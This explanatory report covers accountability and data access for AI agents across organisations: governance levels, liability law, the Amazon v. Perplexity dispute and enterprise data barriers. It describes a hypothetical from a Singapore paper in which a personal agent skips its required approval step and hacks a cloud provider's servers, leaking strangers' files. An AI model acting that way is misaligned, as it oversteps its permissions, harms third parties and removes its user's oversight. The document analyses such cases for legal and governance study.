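# AI agents across organisations: access to data and accountability for harm

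## Agents, organisations and the meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, with an AI model choosing the steps and ordinary software carrying them out. While a simple chatbot only answers questions, an agent can also search a website, fill in a form, change a database or send a payment, and the person who made the request may see only the result. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Some of this work requires an agent to use data and services that belong to someone other than the company running it. The agent then needs permission to use them, and somebody has to be accountable if it causes harm.

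*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A large language model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input, while other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. The loop lets an agent that meets an obstacle try another route, even one that no programmer specified in advance, which makes agents useful but also hard to predict.

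### One task, two companies

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's in-house assistant to book a flight to Sydney for a conference next week and two nights at a hotel near the venue. The assistant can look up the dates and the address, then pass the request to a second agent that makes bookings. If it passes the request on as a sentence of prose, it may omit the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent then fills the gaps with its default, an executive leaving from head office, and books the contractor a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the assistant used a form instead, the empty fields would stop the booking until someone asked the contractor for the missing details.

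Now suppose the airline sells its seats through its own agent. The order crosses a company boundary, and each party has a distinct role. The contractor is the user, because he or she typed the request. The company is the principal, because its agents act on its behalf, and also the deployer, because it put them to work and set their task and permissions. The developer is the firm that built the model or the agent product, and it has probably never heard of the contractor. The airline is the counterparty, and it sees only a valid order for an expensive seat.

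Roles can overlap. Someone who uses a personal assistant agent at home is both user and principal. The term "developer" can also cover several firms. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists nine kinds of actor, including the makers of the tools that agents use and the operators of platforms on which others build agents. Control is split among them. A model developer selects the training data and runs safety tests, but has little control over how people later use the model. A deployer decides which of its data an agent may read, write or delete, but usually cannot fix a flaw in a product it bought.

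### Three levels of shared governance

How much a deployer can see and control depends on whose agents its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of shared rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The contractor's company is in this position while the request passes between its own assistant and booking agent. It sets both agents' goals and permissions, and can log every message between them and shut either down. But it may still not know why a booking went wrong, because the relevant information may be scattered across several agents' working contexts. If nobody set up logging in advance, the company will have to piece the events together afterwards.

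Federated governance means that several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement among themselves or because a platform, such as an online marketplace, sets the terms. The company and the airline would be under federated governance if they both traded through a booking exchange with rules for agents. Each would still see and control its own agents, but could not see the other's instructions or internal records. Instead of direct control over the other's agents, each would rely on the agreement, which can set message formats and identity checks, divide losses and provide a way to settle disputes. Even a careful participant can miss a harmful pattern that spans many companies, so Reid and colleagues assign monitoring of the whole population of agents to the shared framework. Deals with agents on both sides are still uncommon at this level. Walmart, for example, uses agents from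 the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are people.

In open environments, no single party governs the whole system, and a deployer controls little beyond its own agent. It may not know whom the other agent works for, or even whether the other party is an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty as potentially hostile. A deployer can limit what its agent is able to do, or deal only with counterparties that follow voluntary standards. However, the identity registries and reputation systems that would support the second option are largely immature.

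A company can move to a different level of governance without noticing. A customer-service agent built for human customers falls under singular governance only until a customer uses an AI browser to talk to it. The system then includes an agent that the company does not govern.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Once the wrong ticket exists, "who is responsible?" can mean at least four things. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how different disciplines use the vocabulary of responsibility and finds little agreement. The labels therefore vary from author to author, and they matter less than the distinctions between the meanings.

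In the thinnest, causal sense, a party is responsible for an outcome if its conduct helped to bring it about. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves an empty seat between two strangers, who meet and later marry. The passenger contributed to the marriage but owes nobody an explanation. Moral blame also depends on what the party knew, what it intended and whether it could have acted otherwise.

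Answerability is the duty to give an account to someone entitled to ask for one. Cranefield and Oren describe a process in three phases. One side supplies information, the two sides debate it, and the side that asked reaches a judgment, which may include a sanction or a remedy. A party that did nothing wrong can still owe an account. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and the law can impose it with or without blame. Solicitors Journal warns against confusing answerability with liability. Hong Kong's banking regulator tells bank boards that they remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions, but this does not determine who must compensate an injured customer.

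A hypothetical case from the IMDA paper shows how far the four can diverge. Company Y provides a personal assistant agent under terms stating that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent a link to a document, stored with the cloud provider Z, that contains her contact and credit card details. She also instructs it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight Z is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to fetch the document. The break-in prolongs Z's outage and exposes other people's files, and some of those people become victims of identity theft. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this step needed Alice's approval, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

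The agent's action caused the leak. Blaming Alice seems harsh, since she had asked for exactly the check that the agent skipped. The working group also considered the possibility that every company in the chain had taken reasonable care, in which case only the identity thieves are plainly to blame. The people whose files leaked will want an explanation from Z, which held the files, although Z is a victim too. If the law made the provider of an agent pay first regardless of fault, Y would owe compensation. Under ordinary fault-based rules, it is quite possible that nobody would pay.

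As the number of contributors grows, it can become impossible to tell even who caused the harm. This is known as the "problem of many hands". Some philosophers see a deeper problem, a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

### How the law assigns the loss

Where the parties have a contract, its terms are the starting point for deciding who is responsible. A deployer and a developer can agree in advance which of them bears which risk, and most disputes between businesses in the AI supply chain will depend on such terms. But a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. The strangers whose files leaked from Z's servers have no contract with Alice or Y, so they would have to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

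Negligence is the main tort here. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Alice's case raises difficulties with every part of that test. Y may be too remotely connected to the owners of the leaked files to owe them a duty, because a duty to them would come close to a duty to the whole world. Reasonable care is hard to define for a general-purpose agent, and a user who had to watch the agent constantly would gain little from using it.

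To decide whether harm was foreseeable, courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that type of harm. The exact way it happened matters much less. The IMDA paper applies this to a company with a trading agent. The company may never imagine that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might lose people money, and that may be enough. Some members of the working group went further and argued that unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable, since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly. Unless it is limited to a definite type of harm, this argument would make almost any loss foreseeable.

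English lawyers are fairly confident that negligence law can deal with harm caused by AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues non-binding statements of English law, found "no conceptual reason" to exclude AI harms from negligence. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a summary of the taskforce's statement, careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of task-specific products may often owe a duty of care. Makers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee.

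Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent, but must still connect the harm to the defendant and, in product cases, show a defect. Legislators and courts have traditionally reserved it for defective products and dangerous activities, and the taskforce thinks that in England it typically covers AI only inside a physical product. The Singapore working group, which included people from Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as practising lawyers and academics, was divided over whether to extend it to agents. Supporters wanted to spare victims from having to trace fault through opaque systems. Critics objected that a firm that had tested its agent thoroughly would pay the same as one that had not. The reply was that the careful firm had also chosen to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable.

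Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. The taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, even one that does an employee's job, because the doctrine applies only when the wrongdoer can owe duties. An employer may still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI negligently.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

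An AI agent cannot be held legally responsible because it lacks legal personality, the status that allows someone to owe duties, own property and appear as a party in court. Companies have this status because the law grants it to them, so being human is not a requirement. Even if a court could make an order against an agent, the order would achieve little because the agent has no money of its own.

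Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger, relied on what the airline's website chatbot had told him about bereavement fares and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but denied that it was liable for them. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) quotes the Canadian tribunal that heard the claim, which said that the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* reports the findings that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him false information, and that he relied on it and lost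 money.

That was an easy case, since the chatbot was on the airline's own site and only supplied information. *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore decision, is closer to the hard cases. Trading programs had made cryptocurrency deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the court had to decide whether the party that profited had known of the mistake. Because a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when the program was written. This works for software that follows fixed rules, but an agent may do something that no programmer or user contemplated, and then there may be no relevant human knowledge to find.

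Three researchers at Harvard have proposed a way to classify AI systems by comparing them to dogs, which also cannot be sued. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that they would classify the systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and the owner pays for any damage it causes. Dangerous systems without an identifiable owner are like wolves. The comparison is helpful as long as an injured party can find out who owns the system.

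### Permissions as evidence

To reach data that is not public, an agent normally needs a credential, such as an access token, which lets software use a service without the owner's password. Somebody issues that credential to a particular agent for some range of uses. If the organisation keeps a record of this, the record also helps to show who authorised what the agent did with that access.

Reid and colleagues describe how organisations lose the connection between an agent's actions and a person. Several people may share one account, an agent may serve many users without anyone logging which of them each task was for, or a company may never link an agent's identity to a named owner. If the contractor's booking agent had logged in with the travel manager's password, the records would show the travel manager buying a business-class seat. The remedy is to give each running agent its own identity,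 its own limited permissions and a named person who answers for it.

When agents delegate tasks, one without access to some data can ask another that has it. The second may comply because it mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on less authority than it holds, and that systems check the authority again before every sensitive action. When agents from different companies are involved, investigators also need audit records that they can link across those companies.

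A permission record has limits as evidence. In Alice's case, it would show that she gave her agent one document and never authorised a break-in, but not whether the fault lay in the model's training or in the product that Y built around it. Alice could not have authorised the break-in anyway, because she had no authority over Z's servers. An agent may have its user's permission but not that of the organisation that holds the data.

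## Amazon v. Perplexity: may a website shut out a user's agent?

Amazon and the AI startup Perplexity are in court over an agent that Amazon's customers let shop from their accounts, even though Amazon told Perplexity to keep it off the site. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, decided an appeal in Perplexity's favour. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on what it means to "access" a computer, so the court did not have to decide whose permission counts.

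### From a warning to an appeal

Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant that can search a shop and place orders. According to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*, Amazon had first asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop deploying shopping agents.

Much of the dispute was about whether Perplexity had disguised its agent. A browser sends every website a user-agent string, text that identifies the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to send a string showing that a user had switched on the Assistant. Such a string would have allowed Amazon to block it. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome and of refusing to follow Amazon's Conditions of Use, which require agents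 to act transparently. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet to evade it within 24 hours. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string to escape the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder and said its trespass was no less unlawful because it involved "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Perplexity told Insurance Journal (2025) that customers' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon mainly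 wanted to show customers advertisements.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep the Assistant off its site during the lawsuit. Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, indicated that the decision was close but granted the order on 9 March 2026. It would have barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that it also required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had suspended it until the end of the appeal.

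A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on 4 August, deciding only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the claims and evidence it had presented so far. The ruling made the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon asked for a rehearing, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, so the lawsuit continues.

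### The element that failed

To win a civil claim under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a company must prove five things:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
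5. Somebody suffered a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Chesney had thought Amazon likely to succeed. The customers had authorised the Assistant but Amazon had not, and private account information had gone to Perplexity's servers. As for loss, Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block it.

The appeal panel examined only the first element, holding that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers. It expressly declined to rule on what counts as a loss, so it remains unclear whether a website can reach $5,000 by adding up the cost of its own defences. Intent was not the obstacle to Amazon's claim, but it could be one in a case where no user had directed the agent.

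### How the data travelled

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, such as which product to open. The Assistant follows them inside the browser, Comet requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith took the clearest account of this arrangement from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

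The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith read the word to mean a person, which in law includes a company. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so the panel had to decide who was using it to get into Amazon's servers. Following the Supreme Court, the panel took "access" to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity received pictures of pages that had already reached the customer's machine and sent back directions. Neither by itself amounted to entering Amazon's servers, so the panel concluded that the customer had entered them.

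Amazon thought what mattered was that Perplexity's servers guided the Assistant through the shop, and it pointed to Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout without Apple itself accessing the shop's website. The comparison understates what the Assistant does, because the Assistant, unlike Safari, also chooses the product.

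The route of the data cannot settle the matter alone. A criminal who takes over a stranger's computer and uses it to break into a bank also just sends instructions, and the bank's servers receive traffic only from the stranger's machine, but nobody would conclude that the stranger had broken in. Comet differs because the user asked the Assistant to go shopping. The panel's reasoning must therefore depend heavily on the user's direction, and an agent that strayed from its instructions would be a harder case. Smith left open the possibility that, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself gained entry, but he did not say how much control that would take.

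Two further considerations helped Perplexity. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes against liability. The rule applies even in a civil case, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The panel also worried that if Perplexity were accessing Amazon's servers illegally, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping it. The panel doubted that Congress had meant to make people criminals for shopping with a particular browser.

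The panel's treatment of the California statute is less convincing. That law covers anyone who accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause input to Amazon's servers. Smith acknowledged that the definition might be broader but answered that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. He did not explain why Perplexity could not also be such a person.

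### Facebook, LinkedIn and a police database

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotional campaign, it had messages sent within Facebook to its users' friends. The users had agreed to this, but the court held Power liable under the CFAA for carrying on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The case closely resembled Amazon's, because Amazon had also sent a letter and its customers had also agreed.

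The panel answered that *Power Ventures* had been about authorisation, and that the earlier court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Smith wrote that the two cases differed in several respects but set out only this one. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) distinguishes them on their facts, because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. *Power Ventures* is still good law, so when a company itself enters a website's computers, the website's refusal can still override the user's consent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the new decision but observed that it fell short of the outright reversal some critics of *Power Ventures* had wanted.

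Perplexity preferred *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision about a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to the user. The court found that this copying did not involve access to Facebook's servers. The panel did not think this case fitted either, because the extension only collected what passed through the browser, while the Assistant moves around the site.

The definition of access came from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer took money to search a licence-plate database using his valid login. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. Perplexity built its argument on the Court's description of access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder.

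*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which again ruled for hiQ. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* explains the court's reasoning that the public parts of a website have no limits on access. EFF argued that Chesney should have followed *hiQ* instead of *Power Ventures*, partly because most of Amazon's site is public. Product pages are public, but a customer's order history is behind a password, and Amazon's complaint was about access to private accounts. The panel did not treat those accounts as public pages, and cited *hiQ* only for the history and purpose of the CFAA, which Congress passed to stop people from breaking into computers.

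### Amazon's reasons for keeping agents out

Amazon argued that an agent inside customers' accounts was a security risk, and that several researchers had confirmed the risks in Perplexity's products. This mattered because a company seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The panel found the evidence weak. Perplexity said that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. The panel accepted that the Assistant might introduce some risk, so its finding concerns the evidence Amazon filed and gives little assurance that shopping agents in general are safe.

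Amazon also warned that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and that customers would then think less of Amazon. The panel called this harm abstract and questioned how much customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

Amazon also made a broader argument about control when it asked for a rehearing, telling the court that website owners were "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" the rogue actions of AI agents (quoted in MLex, 2026). This argument has some merit. If an agent misbehaves in thousands of accounts, Amazon may notice the pattern, while each customer sees only one account. But an owner's interest in safety is hard to separate from its interest in sales. Amazon is developing its own shopping agents, and it objects to outside agents partly because they bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

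Perplexity maintained that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers. It also argued that the CFAA does not bar companies from accessing publicly available websites, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). EFF argued that broad readings of the CFAA had already damaged research, security and competition, and that the law should cover only hacking that bypasses computer security. In Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union similarly warned that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

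These are good reasons not to let website owners define a federal crime, but they do not show that Amazon must let in every agent its customers choose. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that people would face unexpected legal risk if they had to confirm their permission before visiting each website. But he also noted that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that server owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, though he expects them to claim more than they need.

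### If the agent runs on the developer's servers

Some agents work in a browser that the developer runs in its own data centre. Such an agent would log in to Amazon from the developer's server, request the kettle page directly and send the customer only the result. Cooley warns developers that these agents carry more risk, because the panel relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's. If a court found that the developer had accessed the site, it would then have to consider authorisation, and under *Power Ventures* a cease-and-desist letter would weigh heavily against the developer.

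The developer would still have an argument. Goldman compares the case to a copyright dispute over Cablevision's remote recording service, in which the court held that customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though Cablevision owned the equipment. By the same reasoning, a customer who directs an agent in a data centre might be the one who accesses Amazon. Goldman also cites a 2007 case that points the other way, in which Ticketmaster beat RMG. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, as he understands the facts, which are murky, relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG. He expects courts to examine what each developer does to help its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

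It is odd for the legal outcome to depend so much on where the browser runs. In both arrangements the customer gives the same instruction and Amazon receives the same order, and routing the traffic through a home computer may not reduce the security risk. Developers now have a legal reason to route it that way.

Amazon is also challenging the facts behind the August decision. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than exchange screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer, the district court could rule differently while still following the panel's reasoning.

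### Contracts and technical blocks

The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Customers agree to those terms when they use the site, and the terms, as quoted by The Decoder, ban "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools". A customer who sends an agent may therefore breach the contract. However, Amazon has little to gain from suing its own customers and would presumably prefer to pursue Perplexity.

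That is harder, because Perplexity is not a party to Amazon's contract with its customers. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms, or sue in tort. It could argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts, or that the Assistant's traffic was trespass to chattels, an old tort of interfering with someone's movable property that website owners have applied to servers. The panel did not rule on any such claim. According to Constantin, Amazon has relied on contract law instead of hacking law in its latest moves.

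Amazon can also try to block agents by technical means, unless a statute gives customers a right to the data. Nothing in the opinion requires it to serve an agent. On 20 September 2026, ten days after the court refused a rehearing, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use login details without seeing them. Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents are next, according to TechSpot's *Amazon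 is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon's spokesperson compared agents like Muse to food delivery apps, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that brings in new customers better than one that helps a customer use an existing Amazon account.

A block works only if the website can recognise the agent. Websites usually turn away automated visitors with robots.txt, a public file that lists unwanted programs by the names in their user-agent strings. Compliance is voluntary. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had already used the file against OpenAI's software, including the program that fetches live information for ChatGPT. But Manic (2026) points out that Meta's Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead. A website that cannot identify an agent by name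 has to detect it from other signs, and the developer can update the software in response, as Amazon says Perplexity did within a day.

The law is unsettled on whether a developer may help its users evade a block. By the panel's reasoning, Perplexity does not access Amazon's computers, so evading the barrier would not by itself make it liable under the CFAA. The customer faces more legal risk, because the panel said that the customer is the one who accesses the site. The panel thought users were unlikely to be criminally liable on the facts before it, but those facts did not include a customer who had seen Amazon's notice and looked for a way round it.

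### Who pays for six kettles?

If the Assistant orders six kettles when the customer asked for one, the panel's conclusion that the customer accessed Amazon's computers does not determine who bears the cost. Smith wrote that there was almost no case law on how to assign responsibility for AI agents, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort.

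The opinion does give Amazon a useful argument against a customer who refuses to pay. The order came from the customer's account, through a tool the customer chose. A court that treated the Assistant as the customer's tool for accessing the shop might well treat it as the customer's tool for buying there too. Amazon would still have to deal with any consumer rights to cancel the order or return the goods, and with the rules on mistaken orders.

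Perplexity's position against the same customer is weaker. Calling the Assistant a tool does not protect the company that made it, since manufacturers can be liable for badly made tools. Perplexity also told the court that the Assistant had no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do". That is a fair description of buying the right kettle, but nobody directed the Assistant to buy the other five. To recover their cost, the customer would probably have to show that Perplexity had been careless or had broken a promise, and Perplexity's terms might limit what it owed.

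The customer would also need evidence of what went wrong. Perplexity is the company most likely to have it, because the screenshots and instructions that led to the order passed through its servers. Amazon received an order from what looked like an ordinary browser. If Perplexity had used the user-agent string that Amazon wanted, Amazon would at least have known at the time that an agent was involved.

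## What keeps company agents from the data they need

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned an outsider's agent, but companies also struggle to give their own agents data they already hold. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software. Three of the companies had fewer than 100 employees, and seven had more than 1,000.

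The researchers rated each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice in its regular work. Seven companies were at level 1, where the employer provides assistants that write, debug or explain code. Four were at level 2, where agents handle narrow tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and a person or an automated test checks the output. One was at level 3, where several agents divide a larger job. No company had reached level 4, where agents build complete software from a general request, or level 5, where they also monitor and repair it.

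Participants kept running into the same four barriers:

1. Company information was scattered across many sources, and there was more of it than an agent could use at once.
2. Models did poorly on in-house programming languages, hardware and terminology that had barely featured in their training.
3. Agents behaved unpredictably, so nobody could document the limits of their behaviour as safety rules require.
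4. Confidentiality kept some data on company premises, where firms often had to use smaller and weaker models.

Four companies had experimented with agents more advanced than those in their regular work. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe what the companies tried by group:

| Companies | In regular use | Tried beyond that | Response, and what remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at level 1 | Assistants | Nothing reported | Local tools or manual review, but no stable way of working |
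| Two at level 1 | Assistants | Searching for product information; a code-review agent | Restricted tasks, which they were still evaluating |
| Two at level 2 | Agents for narrow tasks | Nothing reported | Human and formal review, which remained costly |
| Two at level 2 | Agents for narrow tasks | Risk assessment, test generation and review by several agents | Better search, local models and guardrails, all only partly effective |
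| One at level 3 | Several agents working together | Nothing reported | The cloud platform's own tools, with people still judging the output |

The sample is too small to show how common each level is in industry. Four of the large companies had only one participant each. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and relied on what participants told them.

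Unpredictable behaviour is a problem even when an agent has all the data it needs. The other barriers are about access, which an agent can lack for four kinds of reason. The data may be missing or unintelligible to the agent. It may be in a system that does not connect to the agent's own. Somebody may have refused permission or granted it with the wrong scope. The law may also limit who can use the data and for what purpose. A company that misidentifies the reason may spend money on the wrong remedy, such as a better model when the agent lacks permission to read the file.

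### Data that an agent cannot find or understand

One level 1 company used an agent to search for product knowledge scattered across the organisation. It avoided using AI to write code for its devices because reviewing and debugging that code was still difficult. A participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, since "the agents do not have all the information". A developer who finds two conflicting documents can ask a colleague which one is out of date, but an agent can find out only if somebody has written the answer down or arranged for it to ask.

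A level 2 company in a safety-regulated industry tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This worked for direct questions about well-organised documents but failed on questions that spanned requirements, system design, regulations and code. Storing the links between sources as a graph improved the results, but the company had to define in advance what knowledge the graph would cover for each use.

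The building industry has similar problems. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies on preparing data for AI in the design, construction and running of buildings. Digital building models, schedules and cost databases have defined fields that software can read. But most of the knowledge that matters for decisions, and nearly all the legal commitments, are in the ordinary prose of contracts, reports and meeting minutes. Different people maintain the two kinds of record, and they rarely write down how one relates to the other.

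Suppose an agent has to work out whether a builder is allowed to finish late because the windows arrived late. The schedule gives the delivery date, the contract defines an acceptable delay, and the minutes of a March meeting record that the client agreed to wait. An agent that reads only the schedule and the contract could confidently give the wrong answer.

Ersoz and colleagues propose six tests of whether a data source is ready for agents: whether software can retrieve a specific item, whether the data's meaning is explicit, whether its origin and current version are clear, whether it comes at a useful level of detail, whether it is up to date, and whether the organisation can enforce permissions on an agent. A source can pass one test and fail another. In the reviewers' own judgment, sensor readings are easy for software to read but their meaning is poorly labelled, while contracts have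 clear versions but are hard for software to read. The reviewers gave no type of source a high rating for controlling agents' access.

Better models may reduce the need for this preparation because they can make sense of messier documents. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that there are no shared benchmarks to show whether the model or the data is the greater limit. But a better model cannot recover an agreement that nobody recorded. Parties to a building project may also deliberately leave a point vague to help them negotiate or to limit their liability. An agent that fills such a gap with a definite answer may commit its principal to something the parties had chosen to leave open.

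### Systems that do not connect

The safety-regulated company had a further problem with its search tool. The cloud-hosted version could read only sources that the company also stored in the cloud, so it could not reach documents kept elsewhere, even if they were clear, current and open to the staff who ran the tool. The level 3 company had a single cloud platform and little old software, which helps to explain how it could put several cooperating agents into regular use.

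Moving all the data to one platform is not always possible, especially when it belongs to several companies. Ersoz and colleagues divide the problem into three parts: systems must be able to read each other's files, they must interpret the data in the same way, and their organisations must be willing to share it. The building industry has made good progress on file formats, but it has agreed on what the data means only within individual projects or specialisms. The studies in the review barely address willingness to share.

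The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a newer standard that gives agents a common way to find and use outside data and tools. With MCP, a company can connect an agent to a supplier's system without writing custom software for that connection. The protocol does not determine which company's version of a delivery date is correct, or whether the supplier should reveal the date.

Ersoz and colleagues warn that MCP could stall in the building industry, as an earlier standard for exchanging building models did. Everyone benefits when data has a shared meaning, but each firm must pay to prepare its own data, and firms that work together for a single project have little reason to do so. They suggest starting with public records, such as planning and land registers, which many professions already use.

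Whoever defines the tools that connect an agent to a system also decides what the agent may do there, such as whether it can only read a construction schedule or also change it. Ersoz and colleagues found that no existing job description in the construction industry assigns this decision to anyone, and that none of the studies they reviewed address who is liable when an agent changes a record.

### What an access token allows

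Once two systems connect, the agent usually needs an access token. Suppose an employee wants an agent to prepare expense claims from her calendar. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, the agent's software sends her to the calendar provider's login page with a list of the permissions it requests, called scopes. She logs in and approves the list, and the provider issues a token to the software. The agent sends the token with each request, and the provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request. The employee can cancel the token without changing her password.

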